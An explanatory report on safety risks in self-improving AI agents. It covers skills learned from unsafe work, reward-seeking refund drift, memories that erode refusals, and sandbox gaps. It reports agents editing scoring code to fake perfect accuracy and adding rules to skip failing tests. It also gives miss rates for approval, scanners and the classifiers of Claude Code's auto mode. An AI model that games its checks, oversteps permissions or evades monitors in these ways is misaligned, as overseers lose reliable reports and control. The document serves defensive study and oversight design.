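
Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds of requests, giving it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its answers stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then started treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was a single simulation, but it suggests that one interaction can be enough to make an agent much less safe.

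A manager who watched only the ratings would have seen nothing wrong, because customers like refunds. The warning sign is a rise in refunds without a change in the refund policy or the products. For the company with the deploy-staging skill, the equivalent is the number of database resets per month.

Skills can preserve mistakes in the same way. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a developer works with a project's code. The user wants the hook to send local settings files to a team server and tells the agent to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a new copy of a project. The agent follows its skill and writes a hook that sends private settings to an outside address.

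Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent or OpenClaw) and a method of learning skills. Each agent worked through nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, updating its skills after every three tasks. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session that carried over only its skills. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations and caused harm in the new session in 15 of them.

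The researchers designed the harmful tasks to produce unsafe skills and ran every agent on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. When they replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. Saving skills was therefore dangerous mainly when the agent had learned them from unsafe work, as it had with deploy-staging and its database reset.

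In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent also completed more of its work in the new session than it did without learned skills, so a user might well have judged the skills a success. Timing mattered too, because an unsafe skill that the agent writes early can affect more later jobs. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, agents did harm in 40.7 per cent of the harmless learning tasks when the harmful tasks came early, and in 19.8 per cent when they came late.

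### A lesson used outside its conditions

Some saved instructions are correct for the job they came from but become dangerous under other conditions. An agent can use an unchanged instruction for longer, in more places or with more authority than its original conditions justified. Chen and colleagues treat this as a central problem in their survey. Step 4 of deploy-staging became dangerous this way once the sales team began using the database.

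In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, which needed a different set of details removed. The tool worked as designed, but it left in ages and postal codes that could help someone identify a patient.

The researchers also ran 25 pairs of tasks on eight models. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time, according to a model that judged the results. The researchers didn't compare these agents with ones that had to write a new tool each time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the danger came from reuse.

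Memories can mislead an agent in the same way. Shao and colleagues created 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each, they wrote records of earlier interactions in which a particular response had worked well. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and advised them to breathe deeply. Seven models made unsafe choices in an average of about 72 per cent of cases with these records and in none without them. The researchers chose records that made the wrong response attractive, but the contrast shows that the memories caused the errors.

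An operator can look for this failure by comparing where the agent learned a skill with where it uses it. A skill learned in one project that appears in another project's log is worth reviewing, especially if the second project holds real customer data. This check is more useful with OpenClaw because it keeps an agent's learned skills together across projects.

### Skills that overlap or disagree

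Suppose the company changes step 4 of deploy-staging to "stop and ask". Three weeks earlier, after a slightly different job, the agent had also saved a skill called release-with-migration, which contains the old reset. The agent opens one skill or the other depending on how a colleague words the request, so it may still run the reset after everyone thinks the step is gone.

According to *Curator*, Nous Research's documentation for a maintenance tool in Hermes Agent, the agent saves a skill whenever it solves a new kind of problem, and without maintenance the user ends up with dozens of narrow near-duplicates. This is the maker's own account, and it gives no figures on the errors these duplicates cause. It fits the finding by Han and colleagues that agents open the right skill less often when other skills are available alongside it.

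The tool archives skills that the agent hasn't used for 30 days, but by default it doesn't merge overlapping ones. It also manages only the skills that background reviews created, unless the user hands others over. In a sample status report in the documentation, the tool manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone. A user who sees the tool running may assume that the whole collection is in order when the tool doesn't manage most of it.

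Hermes Agent's background review can also rewrite skills that people wrote, even those a user has "pinned", because pinning only prevents deletion. A procedure that someone wrote carefully may therefore end up contradicting the agent's other skills, even if that person never edited it. Hermes logs each change and whether the user, the agent or the background process made it.

The most obvious sign of overlapping skills is that a user has to make the same correction twice. Hermes also counts how often the agent loads and edits each skill. Several rarely used skills with similar descriptions are probably duplicates, and a skill that the agent edits more often than it uses may never have worked properly.

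Copying is more serious when the original is malicious. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that agents reproduced harmful code planted in shared libraries when writing their own skills, and that the copies could remain after the originals were gone. Deleting the original file may therefore not solve the problem. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found much more research on keeping bad instructions out than on repairing what an agent has since derived from them.

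### Becoming less cautious through success

An agent that learns from successful jobs collects many examples of finishing tasks but few of stopping, because stopping usually leaves the job unfinished. When it receives a risky request, it retrieves memories that show how to proceed but seldom when to refuse.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent whose memory held strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had this memory and 54.4 per cent afterwards. With the memory, it successfully produced the harmful code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent, and neither refused nor succeeded for the remaining quarter.

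In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on more models, using memories drawn only from harmless tasks. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, and in all 21 comparisons the agent behaved more harmfully after it gained its memories. The table shows some of these results alongside the 2025 ones. A lower refusal figure or a higher harmful-task figure is worse.

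| Study | What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, 2025 | Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, 2025 | Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Memory | GPT-4o | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Memory | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 17% | 23% |
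| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Memory | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 48% | 61% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Memory | GPT-4o | Harmful household tasks carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Memory | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Harmful household tasks carried out | 30.1% | 39.0% |

None of these is now a leading model, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the newer study rules out one explanation, that longer prompts weaken the effect of a model's safety training. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the harmful browser tasks with the memories. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38 per cent, almost the same as before it had memories. Giving the agent more memories at once made it even less safe.

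Part of the increase reflects the agents' greater skill. The researchers read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18 to 39 per cent of the cases from the household tests, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. The agent may have seemed cautious earlier only because it couldn't complete the task.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mao and colleagues, who found almost no harm when agents learned from harmless tasks. But Mao and colleagues then tested their agents on harmless requests, while Zhao and colleagues used harmful ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to do damage when a request calls for it, but rarely leads it to do damage during ordinary work. This is less worrying for a company whose staff make only sensible requests, though an agent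 that reads strangers' emails may find harmful requests there.

The workflow in the table shows how a change can have this effect without mentioning safety. An automatic system called AFlow revised the agent's procedure to improve its programming scores. In the final version, the agent wrote three answers and a further step selected one. When the request was harmful, that step tended to select the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

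In daily use, an agent that is losing caution asks fewer questions, which its owner may mistake for progress. A better check is to keep a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse or question, and try them every few weeks in a test environment. If the agent handles them worse than before, the owner can repeat the test without the agent's saved memory. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe responses fell substantially when the researchers removed the memory, which pointed to the memory as the cause.

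### Changes to the agent's own checks

An agent that can edit its own program can raise its recorded score by changing the scoring code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) shows a mostly harmless edit in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. The paper's definition of tampering also covers edits that exceed the agent's permissions, drop a required test or record a result under the wrong version.

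Researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to examine published records from five systems that improve agents automatically. It flagged tampering in 63 per cent of the rounds of change in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and in 18 to 85 per cent of the rounds in the other four. The problems often persisted through the versions that led to the best agent, so the systems were building on them.

The rates are uncertain because nobody had independently established which of these real changes were tampering. In a test with planted faults, the same model found 75 per cent of the faults and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. At that rate, nearly half of all rounds with ten harmless edits would produce at least one false alarm. However, the harmless edits in the test closely resembled the faults, so ordinary edits may set off fewer false alarms. The definition also ignores intent, so a careless recording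 error counts as tampering.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports that a few malicious training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks, and that these rules still apply during later, harmless work. The paper also describes a problem that can occur without an attacker. When developers tighten the safety rules, older versions of an agent keep the scores they earned under the looser ones, so an unsafe version may survive unless someone retests it.

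An operator also cannot assume that a check is sound because the agent added it. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write small programs to detect dangerous actions. When DeepSeek or GPT-4o wrote the programs, a model flagged security flaws in more than 20 per cent of the first drafts on average.

At the staging company, this failure might begin with a test that keeps blocking deployments. The agent adds "Skip the customer-import test on staging, because it is unreliable" to the project's rule file, and then every deployment passes. One warning sign is that test results improve while staff report as many faults as before. Another is that the agent stops asking permission for something it still does. An operator can also set an alert for any edit to a test, a permission setting or a log, without judging what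 the edit means.

These signs are reliable only if the agent can't alter the records behind them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* therefore recommends that an agent's harness never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system built this way. Even so, it advises people to review the code the system produces before using it.

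### What approval would have stopped

Approval is most useful against faults that a reader can see in a single draft. A reviewer who knows why the customer-import test exists would probably refuse the line about skipping it, and a manager would delete a rule that told the agent to refund anyone who complained. But the customer-service agent in the simulation learned from stored cases and their ratings. Someone approving each record would have seen an accurate account of one refund and one high rating, and no rule to reject.

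Even when the harmful step is in the text, it may look normal. Mao and colleagues had a model rate from 1 to 5 how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would seem to a reviewer, and the average was close to 4 in most combinations. No people reviewed these skills for approval, so it is unknown how often they would have caught the unsafe steps. To spot the problem with the Git hook, a reviewer would have had to ask where the settings files were going and who controlled that address.

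Shao and colleagues' tool experiment gives a rough limit on how many unsafe outcomes tool review can prevent. Of all second tasks, 65.5 per cent ended unsafely. In 34.5 per cent, the cause was a flaw in the tool, which a perfect reviewer could have found. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Only action approval, or a rule about when to use the tool, could have prevented those outcomes.

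A reviewer needs to see the existing skills beside the new draft to find a duplicate. Loss of caution is even harder to prevent through approval. Every memory in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments came from a harmless task, so a reviewer would have no particular reason to refuse one entry and accept the next, though keeping the collection small might reduce the effect.

Approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated agent that has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Two versions of its program arrive in the same number of steps and earn the same score, but one knocks the sushi out of place. A reviewer who sees only the steps and the score can't tell them apart. The company would be in the same position if it approved deploy-staging based only on a report that the tests passed and the home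 page showed the new build.

Failures that build up over many changes have to be measured across those changes. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) uses two measures that a company could adopt. The harmful-update rate is the share of adopted changes that later cause unsafe or incorrect behaviour on test tasks set aside for the purpose. Regression damage is the average loss of performance on tasks that the agent used to do well.

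If the agent adopted 40 changes last quarter and three of them caused failures in such tests, the harmful-update rate is 7.5 per cent. A company that approves every change can calculate the same figure to see what share of the changes its reviewers approved were harmful. The rate may not reveal a gradual loss of caution, because that can happen without any single change causing a failure, so the company should also keep testing the agent with requests it ought to refuse.

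## Automatic checks, sandboxes and undo

A company with one busy developer can't expect that person to read every draft closely and judge every command. Software can do part of this work by scanning a skill before adoption, limiting or reviewing what the agent does with it, and restoring an earlier version afterwards. None of these can replace a person who knows what is on the staging server, but some stop mistakes that people routinely let through.

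### Scanning the text for patterns

A pattern scanner searches a file for strings and code structures that often signal problems, such as passwords, deletion commands or unfamiliar web addresses. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time because it doesn't run the skill or interpret the prose. It is also reliable for checking whether a file contains an exact string, so a company can use one to hold every skill with an "allowed-tools" field.

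Scanners do much worse when the danger depends on what the text means. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested the three scanners whose results appear on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. One matches patterns, one uses a language model, and the third, VirusTotal, collects results from other companies' malware scanners. Two annotators with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They judged that 69 raised a concern that a person should review. The pattern scanner caught only about 22 per cent of such skills, though it wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of the others. The best of the three caught 61 per cent.

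Suppose an agent saves 100 skills and ten of them need attention. At those rates, the pattern scanner would flag about two of the ten and about four of the other 90. Most of its alerts would be false, and about eight skills that need attention would go into use unflagged.

The rates may differ for other skills, because the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive. Skills that an agent writes for itself probably contain less malware and more errors of judgement, such as step 4 of deploy-staging. Pattern matching is worse at detecting these errors than at detecting malware.

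Running several scanners doesn't solve the problem. The three disagreed about 38 per cent of the skills they had all checked (23,702 of 61,990), and Xiong and Zhang concluded that a majority vote couldn't replace human labels. An earlier comparison, *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), also measured agreement between scanners, but agreement alone can't show which scanner is right. *Context Matters* (2026) therefore treats a flag as an alert rather than a verdict. A flag is a good reason to read a self-written skill, but the file is still worth reading when the scan is clean.

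### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox restricts what an agent can do without having to interpret its instructions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code has an optional sandbox that limits which files and network connections shell commands can use, so the agent asks for permission less often. If a script the agent wrote tries to delete a folder outside the sandbox, the deletion fails even if every reviewer missed it.

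A sandbox doesn't protect anything inside its boundary, which in the example includes the staging database. It also doesn't stop lessons learned inside it from being used elsewhere. An agent that practises on a disposable database may learn that resetting it is harmless and save that as a skill. If the company then copies the skill to an agent with access to real data, the sandbox doesn't protect that data.

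The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. It also notes that a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

A sandbox may also have a gap that nobody has noticed. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that rewrites its own program. In some benchmark runs, the agent inherited its operator's home directory, so repeated attempts could leave files on the operator's real desktop. The developers gave later runs separate folders, but they acknowledge that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox. In other tests, a virtual machine received a new address after a reset but the agent kept using the old one, which let parallel runs act on the wrong machine. A sandbox is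 therefore worth testing before anyone relies on it, for instance by telling the agent to write a harmless file outside it.

### A model that reviews each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most action approvals with a model's decision. Anthropic's engineering post of March 2026 describes how it works:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or the output of a command, a separate check looks for text that tries to take control of the agent. If it finds any, the agent receives a warning along with the text.
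2. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands that the user's narrower rules permit.
3. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder, on the grounds that people can review those changes through version control.
4. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project, goes to the classifier. In a quick first pass, the classifier answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
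5. If the first pass blocks the action, the classifier reasons through the same material in a second pass, which decides the matter.
6. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If the session has no interface for asking, the process stops.

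Under the third step, the agent can apparently save deploy-staging to the skills folder without a classifier check if that folder is inside the project. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes the same exemption for permitted file operations in a later release, 2.1.288. Auto mode therefore replaces approval of the agent's actions but not approval of the instructions it adopts. A bad skill can take effect, and the classifier can intervene only when the agent acts on it.

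According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch on Claude Code's auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks. An agent therefore can't remove the permission prompts from the next session by editing that file.

The classifier would have a fair chance of stopping Friday's database reset. Its default rules block irreversible destruction and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that neither can lead the classifier to a bad decision. The text of step 4 would presumably be left out too, in which case the classifier couldn't treat it as the user's permission. But the classifier would also have no information about the sales team's data.

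The March post gives these results for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real actions beyond the user's request missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass reduces false alarms to about a twentieth but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but took something in the session as consent. If a colleague had written "do whatever it takes to get this build up", the classifier might have accepted that as permission for the reset.

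The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic used some of these to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If it had started with a 12 per cent miss rate on that set too, it would have ended at about 8 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to apply to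 new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, so these figures do not measure its miss rate in ordinary work.

In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to make an agent follow hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But nearly all of this protection came from the models rather than the classifier, since Anthropic's latest models followed the hidden instructions in only 0.09 per cent of the attacks on average without auto mode.

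Auto mode uses a few extra tokens for each tool call and sometimes blocks harmless work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to be blocked twenty times. A session that reaches this limit has therefore either run for a very long time or gone wrong, and the user should check what the agent was trying to do before approving anything.

The classifier stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6 per cent. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers say auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session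 can change production infrastructure.

### A model that reviews each change to the program

Ouroboros reviews changes to itself before adopting them. It keeps its tools, prompts and core program in a version history, and each change takes effect through a commit, which is a saved set of edits. Software first runs fixed checks and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the edits change. A panel of models then reviews the edits against a written set of principles. The review can't pass if too few of the models respond. The software checks the fingerprint again before the commit, so the agent can't submit one version for review and adopt another.

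The longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, called Hope, made 1,085 changes to its own program in the 161 days to 6 August 2026. The panel blocked 63.5 per cent of its recent attempts, but Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many blocked edits were faulty or how many faulty ones passed. The high block rate could come from an overcautious panel or from an agent that wrote many faulty edits. The researchers also followed only one agent and didn't compare it with a copy that had no review. Ouroboros did very well on several benchmarks, but the developers froze its program for those runs, so the scores don't show that its reviewed changes are safe.

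The owner sets how much the reviewers read. In one mode, a model also considers how the edits fit with the rest of the program. In a cheaper mode, Ouroboros skips this step, so the panel could miss an edit that is harmful only when combined with older code.

The agent can also influence what later reviews cover. Hope's deeper reviews of its own program kept failing because they included more text than the model could take in, so Hope rewrote the code that assembles this text to favour the files most central to the program. The repair was sensible and went through review, but a person who relies on those deeper reviews needs to know which files they leave out.

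The agent can't change some controls, including a spending limit and an emergency stop. Restoring an earlier reviewed version doesn't require a new review, so recovery can be quick, but it may bring back a fault that a later commit had fixed. The project spent about $110,600 on models over the 161 days. The paper doesn't report how much of this went on review, but a small company is unlikely to want a panel of models to review every four-line skill.

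In EVOLVE, a system Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, agents write their own programs for detecting dangerous actions. EVOLVE tests each new program by running it in an isolated container, and an auditing model checks it for ten kinds of security weakness. If the auditor finds one, it repairs the program and checks it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards programs that still fail and stores the rest.

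The prompt for writing these programs already listed the ten weaknesses to avoid, yet many first drafts contained them. Auditing and repair cut the share of flawed programs from 45 to 8 per cent for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 16 to 2 per cent for finance tasks with GPT-4o. This process takes extra model calls for every new program. When no suitable container is available, EVOLVE has a model predict what the program would do. A prediction is weaker evidence than a trial run because it may repeat a mistake made in writing the program.

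### Whether the reviewing model shares the author's blind spots

In EVOLVE, the same underlying model writes the programs and audits them, and Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that models reviewing Ouroboros can share its blind spots. If an author and a reviewer each miss 20 per cent of faults independently, 4 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same faults, all 20 per cent do and the review adds nothing.

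EVOLVE's results suggest that the overlap is far from total. Four security researchers who hadn't helped develop EVOLVE checked samples of programs without knowing the auditor's verdicts. Across the three benchmarks, they found flaws in 86 of 360 programs before repair, and the auditor had missed 12 of these. After repair, they found flaws in 26 of another 360, and the auditor had missed six. A model can therefore find most of its own mistakes of this kind when it reviews the work separately.

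But the auditor's miss rate rose from 14 to 23 per cent. A rise would be expected if repair removes only the faults that the model can recognise, though six misses are too few to be sure. The researchers also looked only for the same ten weaknesses as the auditor, so neither would have flagged a program that had none of the ten but checked for the wrong danger.

Dangerous commands that a model misses can also be harder for people to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 (5 per cent) that it missed. A second reviewer, human or model, may therefore help less than its overall catch rate suggests.

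A model from another developer may help if the fault comes from one model's tendencies. *Shall We Approve?* ran Claude Code's auto mode with a GPT model as the classifier, so such a combination is possible. A second model won't help if both lack the same information. The text of deploy-staging doesn't mention the sales team's demonstration or the job that locks the customer table, so a model that receives only that text can't account for either.

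In that case, giving one reviewer better information is more useful than adding a second reviewer. For example, Anthropic's classifier now receives a project's current status before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to it. The staging company's software could likewise take the facts about the data directly from the database instead of relying on the agent's account. Anthropic's classifier became worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results.

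### Rules a person sets once

A person can also decide about a whole class of actions in advance. If software enforces a rule against deleting databases, the rule holds regardless of a skill's instructions or a model's recommendations, and nobody has to watch for each attempt. Such rules can be narrow and easy to apply. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid commands that delete a folder and everything inside it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stops auto mode from approving Slack messages and emails to other people.

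In Yan's August 2026 study, people without software backgrounds made much less decisive rules. They mostly chose "ask" and then approved what the assistant proposed. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled anything in advance, 16 as "never" and 10 as "allow". The group's weaker blocking of unrequested actions is unlikely to be due to chance, since the gap from people without rules was 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32).

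The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions but also 11 that the day's tasks required. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering with the tasks, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't know beforehand which requests would come up, so it was understandable that most kept the choice open.

The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. People who used rules took 129 seconds on average, including setting the rules, compared with 142 for people who decided on every action. This difference could be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once.

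Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan categorised the actions by hand for the main experiment, but also tested a model that sorted 120 tools by their descriptions. Simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4 per cent that they shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses only to 11 per cent and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

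Removing the agent's permission to reset the staging database is also a standing rule, and software can enforce it exactly, without a model interpreting the command. The drawback is that a person has to do the reset on the rare occasions when the company needs one.

### When undo is enough

Versioned undo lets an agent use a new instruction without anyone deciding beforehand whether to accept it, and it hardly delays the agent. It is a sufficient safeguard if someone notices the harm in time and restoring the earlier instructions also reverses whatever the agent changed. Both conditions usually hold when the harm is a badly formatted report.

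The second condition fails more often than people might expect when a system has an undo button. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Restoring a skill affects only what the agent will read next, not what it has already done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly reversing an action. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

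A sent message doesn't meet the third requirement, because the recipient may already have read it. The deleted staging database doesn't meet the first, because the skill's version history contains none of the sales team's records, though a nightly backup would recover most of them. OpenClaw's move from approval to undo therefore protects a skill's text much better than it protects the things the skill acts on.

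Many actions that agents can take can't be fully reversed. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115, or 57 per cent, in the class hardest to reverse. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a class harder to reverse and six to an easier one. Anyone who sorts actions this way will probably overestimate how easily they can be reversed.

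Some effects can't be reversed but can be offset. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM, which plans a compensating step for each step of a job and runs the compensating steps in reverse order if the job fails. An agent might cancel a booking, for instance, though the company may still have to pay a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that before a user confirms an undo, the software show which effects it can't reverse. For a learned skill, this notice could list the emails the agent sent and the deletions it made while following the skill.

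Restoring an old version can also destroy good work. In experiments with text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring the original file erased changes someone else made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. The same can happen with a skill. If the agent adds a faulty line on Monday and a useful one on Wednesday, going back to Sunday's version removes both, so it is better to delete only the faulty line.

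Another risk, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), is that when the agent itself is restored to an earlier point, it may repeat an action it has already taken in another system, using a slightly different request that the other system treats as new. A customer could receive the same refund twice. To prevent this, the software needs to record the agent's completed outside actions separately from the memory that gets restored.

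Noticing the harm in time can be just as hard. Software can detect some sudden losses, and an automatic rescue mechanism responded when almost all the files in one of Ouroboros's working folders disappeared before a commit. But a misleading memory note may cause no obvious failure for months, and by then the agent may have based many decisions on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback of those decisions the rarest capability among the memory systems it surveyed, because it requires a record of which decisions relied on which notes. The last good version may also be gone by then. If OpenClaw keeps ten versions of a skill and the agent edits it twice a week, a good version is gone after about five weeks.

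The staging company could rely on undo for deploy-staging if the agent could no longer delete the database, or if the software always copied the database before a reset. Waghmare and Sufi would also have the software confirm that the copy exists before the reset, and treat the reset as irreversible if it can't. With either safeguard, a failed migration would most likely just delay a deployment. Someone would notice the delay within hours and could correct the skill the same day.

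## Deciding whether to wait, with a worked calculation

The staging company can decide some cases by the kind of file. It holds a change to permissions for approval and lets a note about email style take effect immediately. For the many skills in between, it can compare what approval would save with what it would cost. This comparison needs seven numbers. The company has to guess most of them, but a rough guess is often enough.

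### The rule, step by step

Suppose the agent has written an instruction and nobody knows yet whether it is good. Let *q* be the chance that it is bad, and *H* the total harm a bad instruction does over all its uses before someone undoes the instruction. If the agent uses the instruction at once, the company loses *q* × *H* on average.

If the company waits for approval, it pays the cost of review, *r*, whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer stops a share *c* of bad instructions (the catch rate), and the rest still do their harm. A good instruction goes unused during the wait, so the company loses the benefit *B* it would have brought in that time. The reviewer may also reject a good instruction, with probability *f*, and then the company loses the instruction's later value, *V*.

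| | If the instruction is bad (chance *q*) | If it is good (chance 1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Use at once | Lose *H* | Lose nothing |
| Wait for approval | Pay *r*; lose *H* if the reviewer misses the fault | Pay *r*; lose *B*; lose *V* if the reviewer rejects it |

Subtracting one row from the other, with each outcome weighted by its chance, gives the rule. Approval pays when

*c* · *q* · *H* > *r* + (1 − *q*)(*B* + *f* · *V*)

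The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus what the company loses when a good instruction waits or never goes live.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a simpler version of this rule for deciding when a person should check figures that software has read from a document. It accounts for errors the reviewer misses but omits delay and wrongly rejected work, which both matter for skills because a skill does nothing until someone approves it.

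The catch rate has to be specific to the faults that cause the harm. A reviewer of deploy-staging might nearly always spot the database reset but almost never suspect the lock, so an average catch rate for "bad skills" would be misleading.

### An inbox checklist and a deployment script

The figures in these two examples are illustrative. The first instruction is a checklist for sorting one employee's email. A bad checklist might label some messages wrongly for a few days. The second is a script that installs new versions of the application on the server customers use. A bad script could take the service down or damage data. Reviewing the script costs more than reviewing the checklist because it includes a trial run.

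| | Inbox checklist | Deployment script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is bad, *q* | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Harm before someone undoes it, *H* | $20 | $50,000 |
| Catch rate, *c* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cost of review, *r* | $5 | $30 |
| Benefit lost while waiting, *B* | $4 | $40 |
| Chance of rejecting a good one, *f* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Later value of a good one, *V* | $60 | $2,000 |
| Gain from approval | $1.60 | $1,000 |
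| Cost of approval | $10.60 | $163 |
| Decision | Use at once | Wait |

For the checklist, the gain is 0.4 × 0.2 × $20 = $1.60, and the cost is $5 + 0.8 × ($4 + 0.05 × $60) = $10.60. A better reviewer wouldn't change the answer, because even one who caught every bad checklist would prevent only $4 of harm on average, which is less than the $5 cost of the review.

For the script, the gain is 0.4 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $1,000, and the cost is $30 + 0.95 × ($40 + 0.05 × $2,000) = $163. The script is a quarter as likely as the checklist to be bad, but a bad script does so much more harm that waiting is clearly worthwhile. On average, $95 of that cost comes from rejecting good scripts. A reviewer who corrects a faulty line instead of rejecting the whole script would avoid most of that loss.

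Approval of the script costs $163, and a perfect reviewer would prevent $2,500 of harm, so approval is worth its cost only if the catch rate is at least about 6.5 per cent. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands overall, which is above that threshold, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Those rates are for commands rather than scripts, but they show that fatigue alone could change the decision.

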